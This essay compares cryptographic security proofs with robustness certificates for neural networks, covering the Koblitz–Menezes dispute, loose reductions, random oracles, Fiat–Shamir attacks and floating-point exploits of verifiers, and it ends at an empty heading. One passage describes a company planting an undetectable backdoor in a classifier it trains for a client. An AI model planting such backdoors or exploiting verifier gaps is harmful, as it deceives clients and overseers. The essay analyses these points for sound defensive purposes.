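A protocol description can depend on an assumption that nobody checks. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of a protocol in which Bob sends Alice a value of a certain mathematical form. If Alice's software never checks the form, a dishonest Bob can send something else, and the proof no longer applies. A certificate for the sign reader usually starts from a finished grid of 12,288 numbers, so it leaves unchecked everything that the camera and its software did to produce them.

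A definition of security can be so weak that proving a system meets it is worthless. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls an operating system developer whose formula was supposed to express that the system did not leak information. Lipton proved at the blackboard that every function satisfies the formula, so satisfying it was no evidence that the system kept information secret. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, considers a definition that counts an encryption scheme as secure if attackers cannot find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets this definition. Certificates have the same weakness, as with the useless classifier that smoothing would certify at every input.

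Cryptographic proofs and robustness certificates need different kinds of checking. Cryptographers write one reduction for a whole scheme, and other people can read it. A robustness verifier is a program that produces a new proof for every image. Nobody reads most of these proofs, so reviewers have to trust the program, and a single bug in it could produce many false certificates.

### A conditional guarantee and a local one

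The main difference is clearest with the two guarantees side by side. In simplified form, the proof for Full Domain Hash establishes:

*If no efficient program can undo RSA, then no efficient program can forge Alice's signature on any message.*

A certificate establishes only that one picture keeps its label under every change within the radius.

The first guarantee depends on an unproved assumption that cryptographers cannot easily remove. An attacker with unlimited time could try every number below n until one passed Bob's check, so the proof has to assume that the attacker's computing power is limited and that some problem is too hard for such an attacker. Proving that RSA is hard to undo would settle the P versus NP question, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

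Certificates from exact verifiers do not need this assumption. A large quantum computer could factor n and forge Alice's signatures, but no computer could find a successful attack within the radius of a true certificate, because none exists.

This also holds against attackers with secret knowledge. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a set of course slides from MIT, describe a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant a backdoor that lets it change any input's label by altering the input slightly. A client who can only query the classifier has no efficient way to detect the backdoor. But a sound verifier that analyses the network could not certify any input whose label the backdoor can change within the radius. The missing certificate would not reveal the backdoor, though,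 because verifiers also fail to certify many harmless networks.

By accepting their assumption, cryptographers get a guarantee that covers far more cases. The signature proof applies to messages nobody has written yet, whereas a local certificate covers only images close to one picture.

An attacker who stays within the signature proof's model needs a mathematical breakthrough on a problem that many experts have studied. Getting around a certificate only requires making a larger change than it covers, which may take no special skill. A certificate gives more certainty than the proof about what it covers, but it's usually much weaker evidence that the whole system will resist attack.

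Cryptographers also have an easier time defining what they want to prevent. Bob wants to know whether Alice signed a message, and the standard definition of forgery is close to that. It does not cover every kind of cheating, such as an online lottery player who might profit by claiming Alice's existing signature as their own. But the distance between two pictures is a much poorer substitute for whether both show the same sign.

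### The dispute over the word "proof"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, began publishing criticisms of security proofs in 2004. Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in 2006 that their claims were "utterly wrong". The argument reached a wider audience in 2007, when Koblitz published an article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* and several cryptographers wrote replies.

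Koblitz and Menezes object first to the word "proof", which they argue suggests complete certainty and a long technical text that outsiders should not expect to understand or question. They prefer "argument", because it encourages people to read and object. In 2019 they quoted an overconfident claim that Victor Shoup, a leading cryptographer, had made two decades earlier. Shoup wrote that a reduction essentially rules out all shortcuts, even ones that nobody has imagined, and leaves attackers no option except to solve the hard problem.

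The two sides disagree about terminology less than they seem to. Like Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich dislikes the phrase "provable security", but for a different reason. He thinks "provable" adds nothing, since scientists should not call a scheme secure unless they can establish that it is. Mihir Bellare, who helped develop the field, wrote that cryptographers provide a reduction rather than prove a scheme secure, and Koblitz and Menezes took the term "reductionist security" from him.

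Katz disagrees with Koblitz and Menezes about whether security proofs deserve less trust than other mathematics. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) accepts that their earlier papers contained some valid points, but he rejects their conclusions and maintains that security proofs are as meaningful as any other mathematical proofs. A successful attack on a scheme does not make its proof wrong, because the proof always refers to a particular definition of security, and no single definition suits every use.

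Katz is right about the logic, but his defence does not answer the complaint about how people understand the claim. A buyer told that a product is "provably secure" may not know that the claim depends on a definition, and the same applies to a buyer told that a sign reader is "certifiably robust".

### Whether proofs discourage scrutiny

Koblitz and Menezes also argue that people examine a scheme less carefully once they believe it has been proved secure. Their best evidence is a widely adopted encryption scheme whose proof contained an error that nobody noticed for seven years. They contrast this with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a referee found a subtle gap within two months. They mainly blame pressure to publish. Cryptographers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's main online archive in 2002 and about 24 a week in 2018. Conference reviewers often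 do not have to read the appendices that contain the proofs.

Goldreich answers that mistakes are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully, not to abandon it. Barak (2007), in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, concedes that cryptography may have somewhat more incorrect proofs than other areas of mathematics, but he expects this in a young field and thinks repeated checking will improve matters. He accuses Koblitz of generalizing from a few anecdotes.

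Neither side provides the figures that would settle the dispute. Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of flawed proofs, but not how many proofs turned out to be sound. Goldreich asserts that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no count either. The evidence shows that publication in a leading venue is not enough to establish that a proof is correct, but not that schemes would be safer without proofs.

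### Whether proofs can anticipate attackers

Goldreich's main argument starts from the fact that the attacker has the advantage of acting second and can study the design first. The designer should therefore make assumptions only about the attacker's computing power, not about the attacker's strategy. An informal argument relies on the designer's intuition, but the attacker's intuition is the one that matters. Goldreich concludes that rigorous analysis, which is valuable in every science, is indispensable in cryptography.

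Full Domain Hash illustrates his point. The solver runs the forger without relying on how it works, so the proof covers methods of forgery that nobody has thought of yet.

However, the proof covers only what is in the definitions, which people have to write in advance. The forger in the definition sees Alice's signatures, but not how long her computer takes to produce each one or how much electricity it uses. Real attackers have learned secret keys from such measurements. Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to look for a formal model that captures every such leak, and they recommend practical countermeasures designed for each case.

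Goldreich replies that inadequate definitions, not the proofs, are to blame for failures like these. Barak concedes more to the critics and calls modelling an inherent difficulty of cryptography, but he notes that designers who work without proofs face it too. He thinks the only systematic way to make progress is to write precise definitions, study them with proofs, and correct the weaknesses this exposes.

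Both arguments can be right. Goldreich explains why, within a given model, a proof is better than a list of known attacks, and the critics point out that designers still need foresight to choose the model. The critics' point is stronger for certificates, because a small radius leaves out much of what an attacker could do.

### When a proof and expert judgement disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about what to do when one scheme has a stronger proof than another but experienced people see no practical difference between them. Katz and a colleague designed a variant of Full Domain Hash in which Alice adds one random bit to each message before hashing it. With this bit, the solver no longer has to guess which message the forger will choose, so the proof gives a stronger guarantee.

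Koblitz and Menezes find it implausible that one bit makes signatures appreciably harder to forge in practice, and they recommend the original scheme. Goldreich rejects this kind of reasoning. He asks how they can insist that removing the bit makes no difference when the only known proof depends on it. He would not object if they presented their view as a conjecture, but he objects to their using a proof for one scheme as grounds for confidence in another.

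Koblitz and Menezes admit that their recommendations are highly controversial and that nobody can prove or disprove them, so they could accept Goldreich's label without giving up much. But the label would not help a developer choose between the schemes, because the weaker guarantee might mean that the original scheme is easier to attack, or only that it is harder to analyse.

The choice between Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks raises the same problem for certificates. A reviewer who prefers the narrower network because of its higher certified accuracy is following the proof, as Goldreich would advise. Preferring the wider network means relying on a conjecture, and that should be stated in the safety case.

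### Common ground

The two sides agree on much of what proofs are good for, despite the hostile tone of their dispute. Koblitz and Menezes write that proofs make designers more precise and rule out certain kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on other attacks and on the assumptions. Katz had called Koblitz's attitude to cryptographers "snobbery at its purest", and Koblitz and Menezes use the same phrase for anyone who would reject security proofs just because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

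Damgård (2007) argues in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* that people often overlook or misunderstand how far a system can be proved secure and what theoretical results mean in practice. He asks both theorists and practitioners to think more consciously about these questions.

The two sides also recommend similar checks. Barak lists three questions to ask about any security proof, namely what exactly it states, whether there is reason to believe its assumptions, and whether it is correct. These closely match the four components that Koblitz and Menezes identify. A reviewer can ask the same questions about a certificate. The first will usually matter most, because a certificate can be correct and need few assumptions but state very little.

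Koblitz and Menezes credit Brian Snow, a former technical director at the US National Security Agency, with the observation that a security proof also helps attackers, by showing them which attacks are not worth trying. If a developer publishes certificates against small pixel changes, a sensible attacker will skip those changes and try something the certificates don't cover, such as placing a sticker in the scene.

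## How much is a guarantee worth when its bounds are loose?

In the Full Domain Hash proof, the solver may have to run the forger many times before it guesses the right message. The proof therefore allows forgery to be easier than inverting RSA. Cryptographers can calculate the largest gap the proof allows, which is sometimes so wide that the guarantee is useless in practice.

### The tightness gap

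Suppose a forger runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a solver that runs for time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. An attacker who succeeds one time in a thousand should expect to make about a thousand attempts, so the cost of an attack is its running time divided by its chance of success. The tightness gap compares the two costs:

*tightness gap = (T′/ε′) ÷ (T/ε) = T′ε / Tε′*

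A reduction is tight if the gap is close to 1. With a gap of 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that forging takes at least 1/2⁴⁰ as much computation as solving the hard problem.

Suppose Alice's key is long enough that undoing RSA takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A forger can calculate hash values on its own computers, so the proof has to allow for very many of them, say 2⁶⁰. In Bellare and Rogaway's proof, the solver guesses which hash value the forger will use, so it succeeds 2⁶⁰ times less often than the forger. The proof therefore guarantees only that a forgery takes at least 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁰, or 2⁶⁸, steps. Ten thousand computers that each perform a billion steps per second would need about 10¹⁸ years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only eleven months for 2⁶⁸. Because 2⁶⁸ is a lower limit, a forgery may still take 2¹²⁸ steps.

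In 2000, Coron's *On the exact security of Full Domain Hash* reduced the loss without changing the scheme. Coron's solver hides its target in many hash values instead of one. In the earlier example, n is 33, e is 3 and the target is 7. The solver picks a random number, say 5, whose cube leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. It multiplies 26 by the target and uses the remainder, 17, as the hash value. If the forger signs that message, the signature must be 8, because the cube of 8 also leaves a remainder of 17. The solver then divides 8 by 5 modulo 33 to get the answer, 28.

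The solver can't sign the messages in which it has hidden the target, so it fails if the forger asks it to sign one. Hiding the target in too few messages makes the forgery useless, and using too many makes a failed request likely. At the best balance, the loss is about 2.7 times the number of signatures the forger requests. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee is slightly under 2⁹⁷, or 2⁹⁸ if you ignore the factor of 2.7. The same ten thousand computers would need over 300 million years.

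Coron points out that Alice can limit how many signatures she issues, whereas only computing power limits how many hash values a forger can compute. If she signs at most 2²⁰ messages with one key, the guarantee rises to about 2¹⁰⁷, so it depends partly on how she uses the key.

In 2002 Coron argued that no proof could avoid this loss. If a tighter reduction existed, one could use it to invert RSA without any forger, by getting a signature from it, rewinding it to an earlier state and submitting the same signature as a forgery. In 2012 Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a gap in this argument. Coron assumed that each message has only one valid signature, but a reduction could give the forger a fake key under which messages have several. The argument works only if anyone can check that a key is genuine, and nobody knows an efficient way to do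 this for ordinary RSA keys.

Kakvi and Kiltz then gave a tight proof, which relies on the stronger assumption that nobody can tell such fake keys from genuine ones. To guarantee that a forger who sees 2³⁰ signatures needs at least 2⁸⁰ steps, Coron's proof requires keys with a modulus n of about 2,432 bits, while the tight proof requires about 1,248 bits.

### The HMAC dispute

HMAC is a widely used method for computing short message tags that let people who share a secret key detect tampering. Cryptographers usually prove results about a close relative, NMAC, and extend them to HMAC with extra assumptions. Both methods use a compression function, which mixes a message into a running value of c bits, one 512-bit block at a time. For MD5, an old hash function, c is 128.

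The original 1996 proof assumed that attackers could not find two messages with the same hash value, even under a hidden key. Later attacks showed that this assumption was false for the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) removes the assumption and proves that NMAC's tags are indistinguishable from random values if the compression function's outputs are.

To turn the theorem into a number, Bellare assumed that the best attack on the compression function is to guess its key. This gave security up to roughly 2^(c/2)/m queries, where a query is a request for one tag and m is the number of blocks in the longest message. For MD5, where c is 128, and messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks (64 megabytes), the bound is 2⁴⁴ queries, or about 18 trillion.

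Koblitz and Menezes criticized this reading in 2012 and again in *Another look at HMAC* (2013). One step of the proof takes the pair of messages that works best against the compression function and builds it into the attacking program. Such a pair must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. The theorem therefore requires the compression function to resist attackers who are given this kind of information without having to compute it. Cryptographers call this the non-uniform model.

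That model allows a better attack than guessing the key. Koblitz and Menezes describe an attacker who is given the input for which one particular output bit is most often 1. Checking that bit helps the attacker tell the compression function from a random one. Using this attack in Bellare's calculation lowers the guarantee to at most 2^(c/4)/√m queries, or 2²² (about four million).

*The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collected the reactions. The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell replied that "there is actually no error", because the proof was valid in the non-uniform model. Bellare objected strongly to the word "flaw", and Koblitz and Menezes changed it to "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint". Bernstein traced the problem to the standard measure of insecurity, which covers every program that runs within a given time but excludes the time needed to find it.

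In a 2014 revision, Bellare accepted that the earlier estimate was too optimistic and gave a new one, based on a version of the proof that needs no free advice.

| Basis for the figure | Number of queries | With MD5 and messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare's 2006 reading | 2^(c/2)/m | 2⁴⁴ |
| Koblitz and Menezes's reading | at most 2^(c/4)/√m | 2²² |
| Bellare's 2014 reading | 2^(c/3)/m^(1/3) | 2³⁶ |
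| Best known general attack | 2^(c/2)/√m | 2⁵⁴ |

The theorem was correct, as Lindell argued, but Koblitz and Menezes were right that the 2006 figure did not follow from it, and anyone relying on the proof needed that figure. The dispute changed what the proof could justify. It revealed no faster attack on HMAC, so it did not change how secure HMAC was known to be in practice.

The critics, Koblitz and Menezes, also made a mistake. An early version of their paper claimed a better bound for NMAC, which Pietrzak (2013) contradicted with an attack in *A Closer Look at HMAC*. In *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC*, Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár (2014) gave a proof without free advice and called its bound "basically tight", because they could construct a compression function for which an attack nearly reaches it. Koblitz and Menezes (2014) replied in *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak,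 and Rybár* that their published version did not contain the error. They also argued that the new bound was optimal rather than tight, since nobody could improve it without stronger assumptions but it still lost a factor equal to the number of queries times the message length.

The radius formula for randomized smoothing is tight in the sense that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, but the radius may still be far too small for the intended use.

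### Attacks on many users at once

Most security definitions describe an attack on one user. Real systems can have millions of users, and an attacker may not care whose key they find. If an attack has a one-in-a-billion chance of success against any one user, an attacker who tries it on a million users has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding against at least one of them.

Reductions lose the same factor. To turn an attack on any of n users into an attack on a particular one, the solver has to guess which user the attacker will choose, so the gap is a factor of n. For message tags, this loss can correspond to a real attack. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, a 2012 talk on joint work with Sanjit Chatterjee, Koblitz and Palash Sarkar, Menezes described a known attack on a scheme with 80-bit keys and 80-bit tags. Against 2²⁰ users, it finds someone's key in about 2⁶⁰ steps, while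 guessing a particular user's key takes 2⁸⁰. NIST, the US standards agency, standardized a version of HMAC with 80-bit keys that has the same weakness, even though its single-user proof is valid.

One way to stop the attack is to include a string unique to each pair of users in every tag calculation, but the known proof for the repaired scheme still has a gap of n. A designer therefore can't tell from the size of the gap which version is safe to use. The gap reflects a real attack on the original scheme, but Menezes and colleagues expect it to be only a limitation of the proof for the repaired one.

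### What to do about a loose proof

The cautious response is to enlarge the key until the guarantee is adequate despite the loss. Menezes and colleagues work this out for Full Domain Hash with a 1,024-bit modulus, assuming that undoing RSA takes 2⁸⁰ steps. Against a forger who computes 2⁶⁰ hash values, the original proof guarantees only 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Raising the guarantee to 2⁸⁰ steps would require a modulus of at least 4,000 bits, and they say nobody would take that recommendation seriously.

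Experts who care about tightness do not always adjust for a loose proof. In 2008 Xavier Boyen compared three encryption schemes and preferred one partly because its proof was tighter. All three proofs were very loose, but an internet standard he co-wrote for two of the schemes did not recommend larger keys to compensate.

Another response is to insist on a tight proof, even if this means changing the scheme or making a stronger assumption. Bellare and Rogaway designed a randomized signature scheme, PSS, to have a tight proof. But a preference for tight proofs can lead to strange choices. In one form of elliptic-curve encryption, users may share one curve or each choose their own. There is a tight proof that finding any one user's key is as hard as finding a particular user's key, but it works only if the users share a curve. Koblitz and Menezes think it defies common sense to conclude that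 sharing makes keys safer.

Tight proofs can also be wrong. The designers of XMSS-T, a signature scheme built from hash functions, published a tight proof that relied on a property a random function almost certainly lacks. Chris Peikert noticed the error and showed how to repair the proof, but the repair could widen the gap by a factor of, say, 2⁶⁰.

Many cryptographers treat a loose proof as a sanity check. They choose key sizes by estimating how many operations the best known attacks need, and take the proof as evidence that the design has no basic structural fault. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS said that their proof did not establish the security of any specific parameters. They chose parameters meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ operations, but in 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found a forgery attack that needs about 2⁹⁵, which did not contradict the proof.

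A loose guarantee can reasonably serve as a sanity check if people describe it as one. Some people read more than that into a theorem about the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by n. The theorem is asymptotic, meaning that it describes behaviour as n grows without limit, and it allows the generator to output a slowly growing number of bits per squaring. They took this to mean that 9 bits per squaring were safe with a 768-bit n. When Koblitz and Menezes put these values into one of the best concrete versions of the theorem, the limit on the attacker's running time came out as a huge negative number, so the theorem guaranteed no security at these values.

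### The post-quantum standard ML-KEM

NIST published ML-KEM in 2024 as a standard for agreeing on secret keys in a way that should resist quantum computers. It relies on a version of the Learning With Errors problem, which is to solve a set of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors.

Supporters of cryptographic schemes based on Learning With Errors often cite a theorem by Oded Regev. It shows that a method for solving typical cases of Learning With Errors would also solve the hardest cases of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Peikert says reductions like this give a "true lower bound on security" and prevent the unexpected weaknesses found in schemes without them.

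Koblitz and Menezes object that the theorem is asymptotic. They cite a concrete analysis that found a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters, meaning that a way to solve typical cases in time T would yield a quantum algorithm that solves the hardest lattice cases in time 2⁵⁰⁴ × T. For those parameters, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the lattice problem takes more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps to solve. Researchers have also not seriously studied how hard the lattice problem is at the level of approximation the theorem uses.

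That analysis did not cover ML-KEM's own parameters, but the standard reflects the same practice. Its designers set the key sizes from the estimated computing resources the best known attacks would need, and did not enlarge them to cover the loss in a worst-case reduction. This was defensible, because keys large enough to cover that loss would be impractical, but confidence in ML-KEM's key sizes therefore comes from years of failed attacks on the underlying problem, not from Regev's theorem.

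Koblitz and Menezes report that standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps. In one apparent exception, the Internet Engineering Task Force changed a signature standard to preserve a tight link between attacks on one user and attacks on many. But the proofs for a single user were already very loose, so the change dealt with only a small part of the problem.

### Loose bounds in robustness certificates

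Robustness verifiers also lose precision, as the interval example showed, but the loss is visible in the result. If a network's predicted label stays the same up to a radius of 0.5, a loose verifier might certify only 0.2, which is still correct. An even looser verifier issues no certificate, so the developer has nothing to cite.

A loose reduction is also valid for the security level it supports. The mistake is choosing a key size based on known attacks and then citing the proof as support without calculating what it guarantees at that size. The phrase "provably secure" doesn't include the guaranteed security level, so a reader can't tell from it whether that level is too low.

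It is easier to find out how loose a robustness certificate is than how loose a cryptographic security proof is. A developer can raise the lower bound on the true radius by splitting the verification problem further, and reduce the upper bound by searching for closer attacks. For a small enough network, the two bounds eventually meet. Closing the gap in a cryptographic proof may need new mathematics, and for Full Domain Hash it took until 2012 and required a stronger assumption.

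Cryptographers can compensate for a loss more easily than neural network developers can. They can lengthen a key, which usually causes only a modest slowdown. No verifier can certify a radius of 1.0 for a network whose true radius is 0.5, and retraining the network for a larger radius usually reduces its accuracy.

### How a certificate can be cited for more than it proves

A true certificate can be worthless if its radius is too small. Stored pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 any two different pictures are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A certificate with a radius of 0.003 therefore covers no stored picture except the original, yet a developer could truthfully call that picture "certified".

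Averages are a more likely source of error. One common summary of a smoothed model is its average certified radius, which counts a picture as zero if the model misclassifies it or cannot certify it. Suppose a developer tests two sign readers on 100 photographs each and expects attackers to make changes of up to 0.4:

| | Sign reader A | Sign reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs correctly classified and certified | 40, each with radius 1.5 | 100, each with radius 0.5 |
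| Average certified radius | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Radius of the typical (median) photograph | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.4 | 40% | 100% |

Reader A has the better average, although its typical photograph has no certificate. The smoothing formula makes such results more likely because the radius grows steeply as the vote nears unanimity. With σ = 0.5, raising the winning label's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.38 to the radius, as much as raising it from 50% to 78%. A developer can therefore improve the average by working on photographs that were already easy, while the hard ones remain uncertified.

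An attacker can concentrate on inputs that are hard to certify, much as an attacker facing many users can settle for any one user's key. If each sign on a route independently has a 66% chance of being certified, the chance that ten signs in a row are all certified is less than 2%.

A developer who takes a loose bound at face value may reject a robust network, as with Kaulen's wider CIFAR-10 network. This wastes a good model but doesn't lead to a false claim about safety. Claiming more than a guarantee proves is more dangerous, and probably more common in a safety case, because whoever writes the case has to condense thousands of separate certificates into a few sentences for a reviewer. A summary that gives only an average, or only the word "certified", omits the conservative bound the verifier computed for each image.

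Certified accuracy at the threat model's radius is harder to misread. For the CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at 8/255, that figure is 35.49%, so a reviewer can see that most images have no guarantee at that radius.

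## What happens when the proof describes an idealized system?

The security proof for Full Domain Hash assumes a perfectly random hash function, but real hash functions are fixed programs. Similarly, most robustness verifiers assume exact arithmetic, although real networks round almost every result. A proof can therefore be correct and have a tight bound, yet still describe a different system from the one people use.

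### The random oracle model

The oracle in the random oracle model is an imaginary service that picks a random hash value for each new message and repeats it if anyone submits the same message again. Bellare and Rogaway proposed that a designer first prove a protocol secure with the oracle, then replace the oracle with a suitable hash function. They argued that this gives much more efficient protocols than the standard ones while keeping many of the advantages of a proof.

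The second step is a bigger change than it looks. A random function on 256-bit messages generally has no shorter description than a table with 2²⁵⁶ entries, which no computer could store, whereas a real hash function such as SHA-3 is a short public program. Attackers can only query the oracle, but they can read SHA-3's code and use it inside other programs.

Koblitz and Menezes report Bernstein's suggestion that people should think of the random oracle as an assumption that the attacker will not exploit any feature of the hash function, rather than as a model of that function. Read this way, a random oracle proof still rules out the many attacks that would work equally well with any hash function.

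### Schemes that no hash function can make secure

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, asked whether any real function can safely replace the oracle in every scheme. A simple example shows that no single function can. For any hash function f, we can design a protocol in which Alice submits each message she receives to the oracle and reveals her secret if the answer equals f's value for that message. The oracle's random answer almost never matches, so her secret is safe. If she uses f in place of the oracle, the two values always match, and she reveals her secret to anyone who sends her a message.

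Canetti and colleagues proved that fixing the protocol first and then picking the hash function at random from a large family fails too. A good hash function should make it infeasible to find an input that has some rare relationship to its output. One such relationship is that the input describes a function and the output is what that function returns for that input. Nobody could expect to find such an input for a random oracle, but it is easy for a real hash function, because anyone can use the function's own description as the input.

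Some signature and encryption schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. Almost any secure scheme can be altered to have this flaw while remaining just as secure in the model. Before such schemes were known, many cryptographers believed that a random oracle proof at least ruled out structural flaws, so that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

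Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what to conclude, so they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti calls the random oracle model a bad abstraction, partly because it breaks the link to the hard problem. Someone who forges signatures by exploiting the hash function may have learned nothing about how to invert RSA. Goldreich, who later defended security proofs against criticism from Koblitz and Menezes, accepts the model only as a sanity check that can rule out some bad designs. He advised against publishing random oracle proofs while people were still misreading them. Halevi would much rather see standards built on schemes with such proofs than on schemes without them.

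### The defence that the examples were contrived

Canetti and colleagues described their own schemes as "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same problem. This was the standard defence of the model for more than twenty years. A survey by Koblitz and Menezes, last updated in 2021, found no convincing evidence of failure, and the only examples were protocols that violated obvious cryptographic principles.

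They also argue that avoiding random oracles can do harm. By the end of 2018, some 300 articles had "without random oracles" in their titles, and some of the schemes in them are more complicated than the ones they were meant to replace. One, a signature scheme that Halevi helped design, allows other people to claim Alice's signature as their own, as in the lottery example. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent do not allow this.

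Other schemes avoid random oracles only by relying on a different idealization, the generic group model. A group is a set of elements, such as the points on an elliptic curve, with a rule for combining any two of them. The model assumes that an attacker sees only random labels for the elements and has to ask an oracle to combine them. Koblitz and Menezes consider this further from reality than the random oracle model, because a well-designed hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to exploit, but every group used in cryptography has some. For example, a point on an elliptic curve has two coordinates, and a proof for Bluetooth that left this out did not cover a serious attack. Koblitz and Menezes therefore object when designers advertise a scheme as secure under "standard" assumptions whose supporting evidence comes from the generic group model.

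### The Fiat–Shamir transformation

A 2025 result about proofs that a computer has run a program correctly made the random oracle model harder to defend. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, are slow, so outside machines do most of their computation and must supply such a proof.

The simplest proofs of this kind are exchanges between a prover and a checker. The prover first commits to a record of the whole computation, which it cannot change later. The checker then picks random places in the record, and the prover must show that the work there is correct. This convinces only the checker, because anyone else might suspect that the two had agreed on the places beforehand.

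In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the exchange between prover and verifier. The prover hashes its commitment and uses the result to choose which places in the record are checked. Anyone can repeat the hash to confirm that the prover did not pick those places freely. A cheat who changes the record to suit the chosen places also changes the commitment, so the hash then selects different places.

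A cheat can still make many attempts, but designers can allow for this. If a false record has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, someone who tries 2⁵⁰ commitments has only about a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of success. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the method is secure in the random oracle model, where the oracle replaces an honest checker. In the early 2000s, researchers designed protocols for which the method fails with any real hash function, but nobody would have used those protocols in practice.

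*How to prove false statements part 2*, a 2025 blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that modern systems are more exposed because they can prove statements about almost any program, including programs that contain the hash function itself. No such program exists in the random oracle model, because a random function is too large to write down, so the security proof doesn't cover such programs. Yet some systems need them. A recursive proof shows that someone has correctly checked an earlier proof, so it has to include the hash function used in the check. Green concludes that the random oracle model cannot establish the security of recursive proofs.

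### Accepted proofs of false statements

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the danger was real for a standard type of proof system based on the GKR protocol. A dishonest prover could get a proof of a false statement accepted, whichever hash function the system used. The false statement has to be about a program written to calculate which places the hash function will select. They also showed that such code can be hidden in any program without changing its output.

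According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the work grew out of the Ethereum Foundation's plan to offer a reward for breaking Fiat–Shamir with one particular hash function. The foundation asked Rothblum to review the announcement. He replied that cryptographers had known for decades of protocols that fail with every hash function, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of this research.

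The researchers warned Polyhedra, which sells a version of the system, and the company quickly released a patch based on their suggestion. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another change a month later. Both changes require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program cannot contain the hash function. Some applications may be unable to accept this limit, and recursive proofs seem an obvious example. Rothblum added that stopping this attack does not rule out others.

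Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the result to systems that first run a program to generate the statement they will prove, including variants of the well-known proof systems Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi also proved that if the first random choice depends on the generated statement instead of the program that generates it, the system is as sound as the underlying protocol would be without the generation step. This design change removes the new weakness, but designers still have to justify using a real hash function in the underlying protocol.

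Experts disagree about the practical danger of the 2025 result. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he describes the vulnerable situations as "still highly contrived", although he thinks the result rules out a general security proof for Fiat–Shamir. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that real applications were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious code, since other programs would probably be more efficient. He worries more about ordinary bugs. Canetti replies that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and that an attacker might slip something into code too complex to audit. Yogev believes thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

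Much of this depends on who writes the program. Thaler's argument is convincing when the people who rely on a proof choose the program themselves. It is much weaker when strangers supply the program, which Fenzi says often happens in modern systems. Schneier was also writing a year before Fenzi widened the range of affected designs. Neither result threatens Full Domain Hash, because it doesn't involve proving anything about a program.

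### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Robustness verifiers idealize the network's arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, and 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

*(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.*

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, often in an order its developer does not control. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and calculate them simultaneously. The order can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of pictures the network processes at once).

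Rounding usually does not matter. In the tiny network from the interval example, the verifier proved a margin of at least 0.6, while rounding in the common 32-bit format would change the margin by roughly a ten-millionth. But rounding can change the label if the margin is almost zero, or if the network contains very large numbers that cancel out.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated the first case on networks trained in the usual way to resist attacks. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be exact, and several versions of the same calculation in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. For each version they found pairs of pictures in which the second was within the radius of the first but got a different label, even though MIPVerify had certified that no picture within that radius would. The first picture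 in each pair was a natural image whose brightness they had adjusted until the verifier could only just prove it robust, so these failures lie at the edge of what it could certify.

Some solvers model rounded or exact arithmetic precisely. Jia and Rinard explain that these solvers are too slow for verifying networks, so the ones people use calculate with rounded numbers themselves.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

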